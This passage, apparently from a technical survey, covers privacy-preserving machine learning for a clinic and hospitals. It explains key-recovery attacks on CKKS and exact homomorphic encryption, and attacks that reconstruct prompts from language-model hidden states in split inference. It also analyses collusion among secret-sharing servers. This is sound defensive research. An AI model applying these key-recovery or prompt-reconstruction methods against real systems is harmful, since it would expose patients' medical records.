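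Take a toy key with two entries, **s** = (5, 12), and arithmetic modulo 101. One ciphertext has **a** = (20, 7) and *b* = 13, and decrypts to 31. Another has **a** = (3, 10) and *b* = 72, and decrypts to 38. Subtracting each decrypted value from its *b* gives

20*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 83 and 3*s*₁ + 10*s*₂ = 34 (mod 101),

and the only solution is (5, 12). The true messages were 30 and 40, with errors of 1 and −2. If the server had seen these rounded messages, its equations would have had 84 and 32 on the right, and the solution would have been (83, 49), nowhere near the key. With two unknowns the server could still try every plausible combination of errors. With thousands it could not, and it would be back at the LWE problem.

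CKKS is even easier to attack in the form people use in practice. For speed, this form treats the lists as polynomials in a ring, a system with its own addition and multiplication. The equation becomes *a* · *s* = *c*, and if *a* has an inverse, the server can recover the key from one ciphertext by computing *s* = *a*⁻¹ · *c*.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. Each library computed a variance, a logistic function or an exponential on encrypted numbers, with parameters that should have provided well over 256 bits of security. In most settings the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly to generate keys and compute on the ciphertexts. Deeper computations gave no significant protection. The attack failed only with extremely large values, where floating-point rounding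 made the decrypted result less precise. Libraries with more accurate arithmetic tended to be easier to attack.

These tests disclosed all 32,768 decrypted values. They don't show how fast a server could find the key if it saw less, such as one score per query.

This does not contradict the original security proof for CKKS, which showed semantic security. In simulation terms, the server may be entitled to the result 30 but sees 31, and the extra 1 has to match the error hidden in a ciphertext it already holds. A simulator that knows only the 30 cannot make the two match.

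The clinic is safe as long as it keeps its decrypted scores to itself. It would take a risk if it sent the raw scores and confirmed diagnoses back to the company, which might request them to monitor the model's quality, and the provider stored them. The danger is greater when many people's data is encrypted under one key. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that upload records under a common public key so that investigators can request statistics. Each statistic may be harmless, but one released result could expose the key and with it every record in the database. The federated scheme described earlier, in which all hospitals hold the same CKKS key, has the same weakness if the hospitals publish the decrypted model at full precision.

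### Hiding the error under more noise

Li and Micciancio defined a stronger security game, IND-CPA-D, to capture this problem. The attacker can also choose computations on the ciphertexts and see the decrypted results, but only where both candidate messages lead to the same correct answer. The attacker could have worked out that answer alone, so the extra access doesn't help in a scheme without errors, but in CKKS, where results contain errors, it is enough to find the key.

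The usual remedy is to add fresh random noise to each decrypted value before releasing it, a technique called noise flooding or smudging. The released value is then centred on *m* + *e*, while a simulator can add noise of the same width to *m*. If the noise is much wider than *e*, the two results look almost alike. The noise hides the small shift *e*, much as noise hid Anna's record in the hospital's count. Li, Micciancio and colleagues use this idea in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* to build a general repair for approximate schemes.

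A server that gets the same ciphertext decrypted many times can average out the noise. With 10,000 independent releases, the average is 100 times as precise as one release. If the noise is a fixed pseudorandom function of the ciphertext, repeating a decryption reveals nothing new, but a server that sees many different results still accumulates information. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-verified proof that the noise width has to grow only with the square root of the number of decryptions, rather than in proportion to it, as a simpler analysis required. For 10,000 decryptions, the noise must then be 100 times as wide as for one, which reduces the precision of every answer by about 7 bits. Under the simpler analysis, the loss would be about 13 bits.

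Developers have adopted the remedy unevenly. After the disclosure in October 2020, some libraries added countermeasures and others warned users not to share decrypted results. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) discussed which applications the attack affects and introduced an extension of the HEAAN library. OpenFHE offers noise flooding as an option. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default mode and does not claim IND-CPA-D security. The paper also warns that the protection can fail if someone sets the parameters for one computation and then runs another. To use noise flooding properly, a developer must estimate the noise of the exact computation, generate a fresh key pair, and decide in advance how many results to release.

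Moderate noise may stop giving enough protection after many queries. *HE-OFT* (2026), a design for federated fine-tuning, adds noise eight times as wide as that of a fresh encryption. For a group of ten key holders, it estimates that repeated queries become dangerous at about 500,000, roughly the number the design budgets for.

### Passive attacks on exact schemes

Exact schemes can have this problem too, although for about three years most cryptographers believed that only approximate schemes did. Li and Micciancio had proved that the two games are equivalent for exact encryption, but their proof assumes that decryption fails with only negligible probability. The exact schemes in common use don't always meet that condition, because their errors grow with each operation and a large enough error makes decryption round to the wrong value. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) and Checri, Sirdey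 and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, used such failures to recover the key.

The method of Checri and colleagues measures the error in a ciphertext by adding the ciphertext to itself until it decrypts incorrectly. Suppose *q* is 1,000 and a ciphertext encrypts the bit 0 with an unknown error of 3. Decryption returns 0 as long as the total error stays below 250. With 83 copies the error is 249 and the result is still 0, but with 84 copies it is 252 and the result is 1. The size of the original error must therefore lie between 250/84 and 250/83, or about 2.98 and 3.01, so the error is 3 or −3. By adding different ciphertexts together, the attacker can also learn which errors have the same sign. That leaves two systems of exact linear equations, one of which gives the key.

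The attack worked on implementations in SEAL, OpenFHE, Lattigo and TFHElib. It typically took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop, with a few thousand ciphertexts and up to about a million decryptions. HElib resisted it because the library tracks an upper bound on the error and returns nothing when the bound gets too high.

Cryptographers call these attacks passive because the attacker never forges or alters a ciphertext. But the attack on exact schemes requires the attacker to choose the computations, and an honest-but-curious provider that runs the agreed diagnostic model has no reason to add a ciphertext to itself 84 times and ask for the result. This attack is therefore a much smaller worry for the clinic than the attack on CKKS, which works on whatever computation the parties agreed to. The exact-scheme attack would matter more for a service that lets investigators submit their own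 formulas.

Threshold decryption is more exposed because several institutions each hold a share of the secret key, decrypt together and routinely see the results. Checri and colleagues show that without enough added noise, any one of these institutions could recover the whole key. For CKKS, they conclude that existing threshold designs are either insecure or need so much noise that the results lose much of their precision.

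Making decryption failures extremely rare stops the earlier attacks on exact schemes, but it requires larger parameters and slows the computation. It also does not protect every variant. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, attacked a much faster form of bootstrapping and recovered the key within ten minutes even when failures were negligibly rare. They also found a fix with essentially no overhead, and they argue that IND-CPA-D itself is too weak for some applications with passive attackers.

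Other researchers think the definition is too strict. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) notes that protecting against every computation an attacker might choose often leads to impractically large parameters. For institutions that train together, *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) favours a relaxed, "application-aware" definition that fixes the permitted computation in advance. This suits honest-but-curious parties well, provided that the software blocks any other computation.

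### The lattice results of November 2026

LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for some of the structured lattices that make this kind of encryption efficient. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, concentrates on two US standards for key exchange and signatures. It doesn't mention homomorphic encryption, which uses the same kind of structure with very different parameters.

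CIRG gives the running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where *n* is the degree of the ring and *k*, the rank, is the number of ring elements that make up each structured piece. For a fixed *k* this grows much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected. The algorithm is nevertheless useless against the standards today. For their smallest parameter sets, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few.

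The speedup applies as *n* grows. The standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security by raising *k*, but homomorphic encryption typically uses Ring-LWE, the version with a single ring element, and gets its security from a very large *n*, which was 65,536 in the CKKS tests. If the exponent grew exactly as (log *n*)², this 256-fold increase in *n* would multiply the exponent by only 4. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reassures users of the standards that their degrees, from 256 to 1,024, are much smaller than the attack requires, but homomorphic encryption can rely on this argument much less.

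*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concluded that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, though the attack is impractical for now. A later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), adds that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank. This caveat offers little reassurance about homomorphic schemes, because their rank is already about as low as it can be.

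The attack doesn't mean that anyone can decrypt the clinic's scans, because it needs a large quantum computer, and CIRG reports no improvement in attacks with ordinary ones. Neither assessment estimates the computation needed to attack homomorphic parameters, which also depends on the modulus and the size of the errors. Ryan says these can decide whether an attack succeeds. But medical records stay sensitive for decades, and an honest-but-curious provider may keep every ciphertext it receives. The privacy of encrypted records that a hospital uploads in 2026 therefore depends on how this attack develops over the patients' lifetimes.

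Many homomorphic schemes use secret keys whose entries are only 0 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1, because this reduces computation. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation of a faster non-quantum attack on Ring-LWE with 0–1 keys. The derivation, which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting, assumes a theorem from other recent preprints, and the savings would appear only at astronomical problem sizes.

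Switching to unstructured lattices would avoid the quantum attack, and CIRG regards Anthropic's other results as evidence that these lattices are secure. But the switch would make homomorphic ciphertexts much larger. Simple LWE encryption uses *n* + 1 numbers to hide one value, while the ring version of CKKS uses 2*n* numbers to hide *n*/2 values, or four per value. CIRG also encourages combining schemes with different foundations. This is easy for key exchange, where two systems can mix two keys, but a provider could not compute on a scan that was also encrypted with an ordinary cipher.

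*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing parameters that can withstand AI-driven advances in codebreaking. Goldwasser co-founded Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption products. Choosing larger parameters is sensible, but if the new attack improves, increasing *n* will add less security than it used to.

### Hidden states in place of ciphertexts

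Computing on ciphertexts is slow, especially for large language models. To send such a model a written case description, the clinic can instead use a split design, in which its own computer runs the first few layers and the provider runs the rest. The provider receives only the hidden states, the lists of numbers (one per token) that each layer passes to the next, and never the text itself. Designs that run the first layers inside an enclave expose the same numbers to the machine outside it.

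Hidden states offer no guarantee like semantic security. The same text always gives the same states, so a provider that knows the first layers can check any guess at the text by running it through them and comparing the results. A simulator that did not know the text could not produce states that passed this check. The text is therefore protected only if the right guess is hard to find, and in 2025 several groups showed that finding it is often easy.

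In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each run a few layers of a model. The honest-but-curious attacker runs one group of layers and doesn't know the weights of the layers before it, but can also submit texts as an ordinary user and observe the hidden states that reach its layers.

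The attack works because the surrounding text changes a token's state only a little. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, the states differed much more at the changed word than at any later one. States for the same token therefore form clusters, and a simple classifier can learn which cluster belongs to which token. Misidentifying one word hardly affects the identification of the next. Tokens were easier to identify from the states of early layers than from those of later layers.

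In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attack the deeper layers. In their strongest setting, the provider knows all the weights. It starts with made-up input vectors, runs them through the layers, and adjusts them until the resulting states match the ones it received. It then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. This search tends to fail in deep layers, so Dong and colleagues limit it to combinations of a smaller set of basic vectors. If the provider doesn't know the weights, it can use hidden states from its own texts to train a second model that translates such states back into text.

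| Study | What the attacker has | Target | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Unlimited queries and similar texts | Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2, BERT | Over 90% accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues | Unlimited queries and texts of another kind | The same models | Over 90% accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues | Few queries and no texts | The same models | Typically over 50% accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues | All the weights | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, middle layer, medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | F1 score of 86.88 |
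| Dong and colleagues | No weights, but texts of its own | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens | F1 score of 81.6 |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. Either level of recovery would expose a patient, because a case description with one word in eight missing or wrong usually still reveals the illness and often the patient's identity.

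Running more layers at the clinic is also a weak defense, because the provider could still read most of the text from the middle layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so to get that far the clinic would have to store and run about half the model, and the company would have to hand over half the model's weights.

Some designs shuffle the entries of each hidden state in a secret order and rearrange the provider's weights to match. The provider can still check a guess at the input by sorting the entries of the guessed and received states from lowest to highest. It doesn't need to find the secret order, which would be infeasible by trial and error for a state with 4,096 entries. For example, if a guess gives the state (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) and the provider has received (0.7, 0.2, −1.1), both sort to (−1.1, 0.2, 0.7), so the guess fits.

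In most current language models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A provider that knows the weights can therefore also recover a text from these states by guessing one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. For 4,112 tokens and a vocabulary of 120,000, this takes at most about 493 million guesses, whereas guessing complete texts would be infeasible. *Hidden No More* (2025) uses this property and reports nearly perfect recovery from models with public weights, even against several defences based on shuffling or noise.

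To hide a word, noise must be large compared with the differences between the states of different words, but the remaining layers use those differences to process the text. Dong and colleagues tested four defences: storing the states with fewer digits, deleting random entries, adding noise to the input vectors, and adding noise calibrated for differential privacy. None of them stopped the attack that works without the model's weights unless it also greatly degraded the model's answers. With differential privacy, the recovered text stayed close in meaning to the original even at noise levels that significantly harmed the output. *Hidden No More* proposes dividing the tokens among several servers instead, so that no single server receives the states of the whole text.

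## What each of several cloud servers learns, alone and together

A provider can recover text from hidden states by checking guesses against them. Secret sharing prevents this. If the hospitals secret-share their records between two separately run servers, each server's shares fit every possible record equally well, but the servers can train the diagnostic model together. The records stay private only if the servers don't pool their shares.

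### Training on shares

Mohassel and Zhang built SecureML on this idea. The hospitals upload their shares once and take no further part. The two servers hold the weights as shares too, starting from random values, and improve them by gradient descent. They repeatedly take a batch of records, compare the model's predictions with the true diagnoses, and adjust the weights to reduce the errors. For a linear model, one step is

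**w** ← **w** − (α/*k*) · **X**ᵀ(**Xw** − **y**),

where the rows of **X** are *k* records, **y** lists their diagnoses, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The step consists of additions and multiplications, which the servers can perform on shares by opening masked differences, as they did for one pixel and one weight.

Each record comes up many times during training, but its values never change, so the servers mask it once and reuse the masked copy. Reusing a mask was dangerous for the two pixels because the mask covered two different values. Here the servers would only see the same masked number again. The weights need a new mask at every step because they change.

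Multiplying decimal numbers produces more digits after the point, and the servers have to drop the extra digits before the numbers exceed the available range. Each server cuts them off its own share. For example, if the hidden product is 123,456 and the shares are 4,000,010 and −3,876,554, dropping the last two digits leaves the servers with 40,000 and −38,765. These add up to 1,235, one more than the correct 1,234. Mohassel and Zhang prove that the result is almost always within one of the correct value. With typical settings, the chance of any larger error in a whole training run is below one in a thousand. The servers exchange no messages in this step, so it adds nothing to their views.

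SecureML uses its small garbled circuits for functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each circuit adds the two servers' shares and returns the sign in shared form, so neither server learns which numbers were negative. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, would take too much computation, so Mohassel and Zhang replace it with a simpler function. Their network classified 93.4% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 94.5% after ordinary training.

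The two servers do most of the computation before any data arrives, when they prepare the random masks and their products. The small network took 21,000 seconds, of which 653 were spent training on the data. The servers were Amazon machines in the same region, each with 60 GB of memory, and the delay between them was 0.17 milliseconds.

In SecureML's protocol for linear models, the servers finish by exchanging their shares of the weights, so both learn the trained model. That would not suit the company, but Mohassel and Zhang note that the model can also stay secret-shared. The servers could then send their final shares to the company, which would add them up itself.

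### Which coalitions can reconstruct what

SecureML's honest-but-curious adversary may corrupt any set of clients and at most one of the two servers. The clients are everyone who supplies an input or receives an output, which in the running example means the hospitals, the company and the clinic.

The table applies this to the running example under three assumptions. Only the company receives the final weights. For prediction, the company secret-shares the weights and the clinic secret-shares the scan. The servers send their shares of the diagnosis only to the clinic.

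| Who pools their views | Training records | Weights | Clinic's scan and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server alone | None | None | Neither |
| Both servers | All, with diagnoses | All, at every step of training | Both |
| One server and one hospital | That hospital's own | None | Neither |
| One server and the clinic | None | Only what follows from the clinic's answers | Both, which the clinic already has |
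| One server and the company | Only what follows from the final weights | All, which the company already has | Neither |

Even a server acting alone learns the number of records, the number of values in each record, the number of training steps and the shape of the network, all of which are permitted leakage.

Mohassel and Zhang allow two of the data owners to run the servers, so the hospitals would not have to hire outsiders. The privacy of the third hospital's data would then depend entirely on the other two not pooling their shares.

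In the faster version of SecureML, the clients generate the random masks, which lets a server and a hospital learn more together. During training, each server sees the current weights minus a mask. If a hospital that generated this mask shares it with a corrupted server, the two can recover the weights at that step. Mohassel and Zhang point out that these intermediate weights indirectly reveal information about the other hospitals' records, so they assume that clients and servers do not collude in this version.

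### Adding a third server or a helper

With replicated secret sharing, three servers can multiply secret numbers without preparing masked products in advance. The owner splits each number into three pieces and gives each server two of them. Each server is missing a different piece, so any two together have all three.

Take the pixel 7 and the weight 5 again, with arithmetic modulo 101. Split 7 into 60, 20 and 28, and split 5 into 22, 40 and 44. The product of the two sums consists of nine smaller products, and for each of them some server holds both factors:

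| Server | Pieces of the pixel | Pieces of the weight | Products it adds up | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 20 | 22, 40 | 60·22 + 60·40 + 20·22 | 19 |
| 2 | 20, 28 | 40, 44 | 20·40 + 20·44 + 28·40 | 73 |
| 3 | 28, 60 | 44, 22 | 28·44 + 28·22 + 60·44 | 44 |

The results add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101. To continue, each server must pass its result to a neighbour so that each again holds two pieces. The servers first mask their results with random numbers that sum to zero, since the unmasked results could reveal something about the missing pieces.

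The third server makes multiplication more efficient, but any two servers can still read everything if they collude, and there are now three possible pairs instead of one. If an intruder had an independent 1% chance of getting into each server, the chance of getting into at least two would be about 0.03% with three servers and 0.01% with two.

A different arrangement adds a helper to the encrypted prediction described earlier. In systems such as Gazelle, the server computes the linear steps of a network on ciphertexts, and the client helps with every non-linear step. Choi, Reagen and colleagues (2022), in *Impala*, transfer the client's part to a proxy. The cloud holds the model in the clear, so in the running example the company would have to run it. A prediction works as follows:

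1. The clinic encrypts its scan under its own key. It gives the proxy a different secret key, and gives the cloud a conversion key that turns ciphertexts under the clinic's key into ciphertexts under the proxy's.
2. The cloud computes the first linear layer on the encrypted scan, converts the result and adds a random mask.
3. The proxy decrypts the masked result. The two then use a garbled circuit to remove the mask, apply ReLU and add a new mask.
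4. The proxy encrypts the outcome and returns it to the cloud for the next layer.

The protocol assumes that at most one of the clinic, the cloud and the proxy is corrupt. The cloud sees only ciphertexts, and the proxy sees only masked numbers and the depth of the network. The conversion key is essentially the clinic's secret key encrypted under the proxy's key. If the cloud and the proxy pooled their views, the proxy could decrypt the conversion key, and the two could then read every scan that the clinic had ever encrypted under the clinic's key and sent to the cloud.

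### A definition for curious parties that keep to themselves

The usual definition of security assumes a single adversary, which works well when one server and some hospitals are curious. But a cautious hospital might expect everyone to be curious, including both servers, and still believe that they will not share what they find.

The usual definition of security guarantees nothing if one adversary corrupts everyone. The simulator then receives everyone's inputs, so it can run the real protocol on them and output perfect views. Even a protocol in which the hospitals emailed their records to both servers would satisfy the definition.

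In *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*, Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova replace the single adversary with several. They describe collusion as exchanging any information that helps the colluding parties learn more about honest parties' inputs than the protocol prescribes. Parties could exchange such information in the protocol's own messages, or before the protocol starts and after it ends. The paper rules out exchanges outside the protocol by using independent adversaries, which share no state. Honest-but-curious parties do not collude through the protocol's messages either, because they send exactly what the protocol requires.

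Formally, let *H* be the honest parties, *I* the parties that separate adversaries corrupt, and *C* a group that does collude. With *m* parties in *I*, there are *m* + 1 adversaries, one for each party in *I* and one for the whole of *C*. Each adversary *i* has its own simulator, which receives only the inputs and outputs of the parties that this adversary corrupts. The protocol is secure if, for every *i* separately,

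(outputs of *H*, view of adversary *i*) in the real run ≈ (outputs of *H*, output of simulator *i*) in the ideal run,

where ≈ means computationally indistinguishable. Kamara and colleagues call this comparison of one adversary at a time partial emulation.

Emailing the records now fails the test. A server is entitled to no input and no output, so its simulator would have to produce the hospitals' records without any information about them. This holds even if everyone else is also corrupt, because this simulator has no access to what the other adversaries know.

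Comparing all the servers' views together would be too strict a test. In the two-server multiplication, both servers saw the same masked difference, 88. Two simulators that cannot communicate would each have to generate this number, and their numbers would match with a probability of only 1 in 101. The simulators would therefore fail the test even though neither server had learned anything about the pixel.

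The new definition adds little for honest-but-curious parties, because a curious server sends the same messages as an honest one. Server 1's view is therefore the same whether or not server 2 is curious. If the usual definition holds when either server is corrupt and the other is honest, each server also learns nothing extra when both are curious but do not collude. SecureML's assumption of at most one corrupt server already covers this case. Separate adversaries matter much more when parties may deviate from the protocol, because they can then hide useful information in the messages they send each other.

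Partial emulation also omits the joint test that exposed the provider who knew the hospital's secret key. If the provider and the hospital were both corrupt but did not collude, each would hold a string that looked random on its own, and nothing would reveal that the two strings were equal. Kamara and colleagues limit their definition to deterministic functionalities, where this problem does not arise. They also stress that they are describing adversaries who do not collude, and that they offer no way to prevent collusion.

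### What the assumption saves

The same paper gives a simple example of the savings, adapted from a 1994 protocol by Feige, Kilian and Naor. The clinic and the company agree on a secret random string. The company uses it to garble the model's circuit and weights, and sends both to a server. The clinic uses the same string to garble its scan. The server evaluates the circuit and returns a garbled diagnosis, which the clinic can decode.

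The clinic's work depends on the size of the scan and the diagnosis but not on the size of the model. The parties don't need oblivious transfer, because the clinic already knows which strings stand for its pixels, but it also knows which strings stand for the company's weights. If it pooled its view with the server's, the two could read the whole model, whereas the same coalition in SecureML would learn only what can be inferred from the answers. The company and the server could likewise read the scan.

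Kamara and colleagues explain why it would be hard to avoid this weakness without heavy computation. If the protocol were safe even when the company and the server colluded, one could treat them as a single party and get a two-party protocol in which the clinic's work did not grow with the model. In 2011 they knew of only one way to achieve that, fully homomorphic encryption, which was too slow to use.

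For training, the parties can avoid outside servers by running a protocol among themselves that remains safe unless all of them pool their shares. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how the resource use of one such protocol grows, using the task of training a small network on images of handwritten digits.

| Parties | Images per hour | Data exchanged per image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,110 | 0.55 GB |
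| 3 | 610 | 2.58 GB |
| 4 | 410 | 6.06 GB |
| 5 | 70 | 57.69 GB |

At this speed, the three hospitals and the company, as four parties, would need about six days for one pass through 60,000 images, and training usually takes several passes. With two non-colluding servers, more hospitals can join without adding computing parties.

A helper mostly saves the client's bandwidth. To classify one small colour image with an eight-layer network, Gazelle's client exchanged 1,236 MB. With Impala's proxy, the client exchanged 0.092 MB. Almost all the remaining traffic, about 364 MB, passed between the proxy and the cloud. Prediction also took 3.3 seconds instead of 12.9, on Intel server processors connected by a fast local network, but Choi and colleagues attribute this speed-up to their more efficient ways of computing the layers. The proxy alone would have made prediction slightly slower, because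 the cloud has to convert the ciphertexts.

### The cost for language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are far larger than these image networks. PUMA, the three-party protocol mentioned earlier, took about five minutes per token with a model of seven billion weights, so a 200-token answer would have taken almost 17 hours. That figure is now out of date, since newer systems run on GPUs and prepare much of the work in advance.

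Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS, their two-server system from 2026, with Sigma, a GPU system of the same kind from 2024. On BERT and GPT-style models, FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast, and its servers exchanged 9–16% less data while answering queries. Preparing the keys took 14–23% less time, and the keys were 20–24% smaller. These gains are useful but modest, and they don't show how much a non-colluding helper saves, since both systems rely on non-colluding servers.

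Systems such as IRON, BOLT and BumbleBee have no helper. The client and the model owner run the protocol directly, so the clinic would have to take part in computing every layer of the transformer. Impala's proxy removed this burden for small image networks.

FuseFSS also avoids two kinds of work that the company and the clinic may need to do. It treats the weights as public by default, so the company would need a variant that shares them secretly. It also assumes that a dealer prepares the random masks and keys that each query uses up. SecureML's servers did the corresponding work themselves, and it took about 97% of their time on the neural network.

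The dealer must also not collude with either server, because it knows every mask. If it gave the masks to one server, that server could subtract them from the revealed values and see the clinic's query and every value the model computes from it. A two-server system with a dealer therefore needs three parties that do not collude, unless the two servers generate the masks together, which takes much more computation and communication.

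### Training without separate servers

Liu and colleagues also avoid outside servers, but unlike in the general protocol, the company trains with one hospital at a time, and the two hold shares of each intermediate value. Each wants protection from the other, so a hospital that pooled its shares with the company would only give away its own records. Even if the company conspired with two hospitals, it would still lack the third hospital's shares. Because only two parties compute together, the speed on the digit network stayed at 97,000 images per hour however many hospitals joined.

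In return, they permit more leakage. After every step, the company receives the change in the weights unencrypted, and the hospital sees the model's predictions for its own records. A weight change can reveal the records used to compute it, especially when a batch contains only one record, so the hospitals can add noise before the company sees the change. In tests on small colour images, the noise that stopped a known reconstruction attack lowered the accuracy of one network from 71.69% to 70.32%, and of a larger one from 90.02% to 89.29%.

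The formal privacy guarantee at this noise level is extremely weak. Its ε is 57, which allows one record to make some outputs more than 10²⁴ times as likely. Five times as much noise lowers ε to 11.4, which still allows a factor of almost 90,000, and lowers the accuracy of the two networks to 57.01% and 85.17%. The noise may stop the attack that Liu and colleagues tested, but that is little evidence that it would stop better attacks.

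An optional speed-up weakens the protection further. The hospital prepares only eight random masks for each type of operation and reuses them throughout training. For each new value *v*, it sends the company

*v* − (ℓ₁*r*₁ + … + ℓ₈*r*₈),

together with the coefficients ℓ₁ to ℓ₈, which it picks at random each time. The masks *r*₁ to *r*₈ stay secret. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the company's view is then no longer indistinguishable from a simulated one. They estimate that recovering one pixel would require searching about 2²⁰⁰ possibilities.

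This estimate covers only trial and error. In the network's first layer, *v* is a pixel, which is small compared with the modulus, so the message is an LWE ciphertext of the kind described earlier, with the eight masks as the secret key and the pixel in place of the error. LWE is hard only when the key has hundreds of entries or more. With eight, standard lattice methods should find the masks after a few dozen training steps.

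A small example with a single mask shows why. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 1,000 and every pixel is between 0 and 9. The hospital's mask is 437. To send the pixels 5 and 8 with the coefficients 3 and 7, it subtracts 3 × 437 from the first and 7 × 437 from the second, so the company receives 694 and 949. Of the 1,000 possible masks, only 436 and 437 would turn both numbers back into valid pixels, and a third message would probably show which is right.

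Without the reused masks, the design keeps its simulation proof but takes longer. Liu and colleagues used an Intel server processor, an NVIDIA A6000 GPU and a local network that carried 384 MB per second. Training a small convolutional network for ten passes over the 60,000 digit images took 7.8 hours without the reused masks and 4.4 hours with them. For colour images, they privately trained only new final layers for ResNet50, a large public network. That took 6.2 hours with the reused masks and would have taken about 27 hours without them, based on the speed they measured. A slower network connection reduced the speed by another 30–50%.

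### Prediction that tolerates two curious servers

*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) is designed to make prediction safe against any two of three servers. The company's own server, A, holds the model's first layers. Two outside servers, B and C, each hold a random share of the weights in the remaining layers. The clinic works with A on the first layers and can then wait while the three servers finish.

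If two servers ran the later layers with an ordinary two-party protocol, they could collude to recover the intermediate values and reconstruct the scan from them. To prevent this, all three servers in SECO contribute to the random masks, and its threshold decryption requires all three to take part.

The clinic gains the most from this design. In tests with ResNet32, an image network, it took part for up to 9.9 times less time than with Delphi, a two-party system, and exchanged up to 18.5 times less data during prediction. It also waited up to 2.6 times less for the answer. The best results came with only two layers on A. The machines each had a 2.3 GHz Intel processor and 32 GB of memory, and were in Australia or North America. The servers take on the work the clinic is spared, and the total data exchanged during prediction is higher than with Delphi.

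Chen and Khisti assume that the user does not collude with any server. B receives the last values A passes on, hidden by a mask that the clinic alone chooses. If the clinic and B pooled what they know, they could see exactly what the company's first layers produce for any scan the clinic chose, and use many such results to work out the weights.

The claim about any two servers also seems to fail for B and C. Chen and Khisti prove it for A and B and expect the proof to extend to the other pairs. But for each non-linear step, B writes the garbled circuit and C evaluates it. B knows which string stands for 0 and which for 1 on every wire, and C holds one string for every wire, so together they can read all the values inside the circuit, including the unmasked results of each layer they run. They also hold both shares of the weights in those layers.

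## When parties can be trusted not to collude

Designs with several servers protect the hospitals' data only while enough of the servers keep their shares private, and no cryptographic test can show that they do. Suppose two servers train the diagnostic model exactly as agreed. A year later, an employee at each provider copies the stored shares to a disk, and the two employees add the shares together and read every patient record. An auditor with a complete transcript of the training would find nothing wrong, because the servers sent every message correctly.

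Designers have to justify the assumption that parties won't collude with facts outside the protocol, such as who runs the machines, what those people could gain by colluding and who could force them to cooperate. Protection depends on the number of separate trust domains, which are sets of machines and people that one administrator, attacker or legal order could compromise together. Two servers in the same trust domain protect the data little better than one.

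### The reasons designers give

Most papers deal with the question in a sentence or two. Kamara and colleagues wrote that collusion may be infeasible or too costly, or that physical barriers, the law or conflicting interests may prevent it. They added that independent attackers, such as a piece of spreading malware and a dedicated intruder, may be unable to compromise the same system. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a private document search for language models, quotes this list 15 years later. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) consider collusion unlikely if the two servers belong to independent providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

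Once the servers have stored their shares, colluding takes little storage or computation. A share is about as large as the data it hides. At 8 bytes per pixel, one server's share of a 512 × 512 scan takes 2 MB, and its shares of 100,000 scans take about 210 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Combining the shares takes one addition per pixel. Physical separation rarely prevents collusion, because the servers in most designs have to exchange messages constantly. Li and Zhang's servers, which evaluate decision trees, never need to contact each other, so a hospital could insist on a firewall between them, but someone at each server could still copy its shares to a portable drive and combine them elsewhere.

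The law deters people from colluding if they expect to get caught, but it does little about mergers. If one provider buys the other, a single company holds both sets of secret shares, and only its contracts and its own restraint keep it from combining them. Conflicting interests don't always prevent collusion either. Competitors form cartels when cooperation is profitable, and two hospitals that compete for patients may both want to see a third hospital's records.

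Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), whose system *SEDML* is run by two cloud servers, argue that cloud providers can be trusted not to collude because they are usually well-established businesses with little incentive to risk their reputations. This is plausible for decisions made by a company's management. It is much less convincing for an employee who sells patient records, because the employee keeps the money while the employer suffers most of the damage. The argument also depends on the misconduct being discovered.

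Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *MORSE*, another two-server scheme, that neither server has a reason to be the first to hand over its shares, because doing so would give the other evidence of a data leak. The recipient could then invoke privacy law against the server that leaked and take over its customers.

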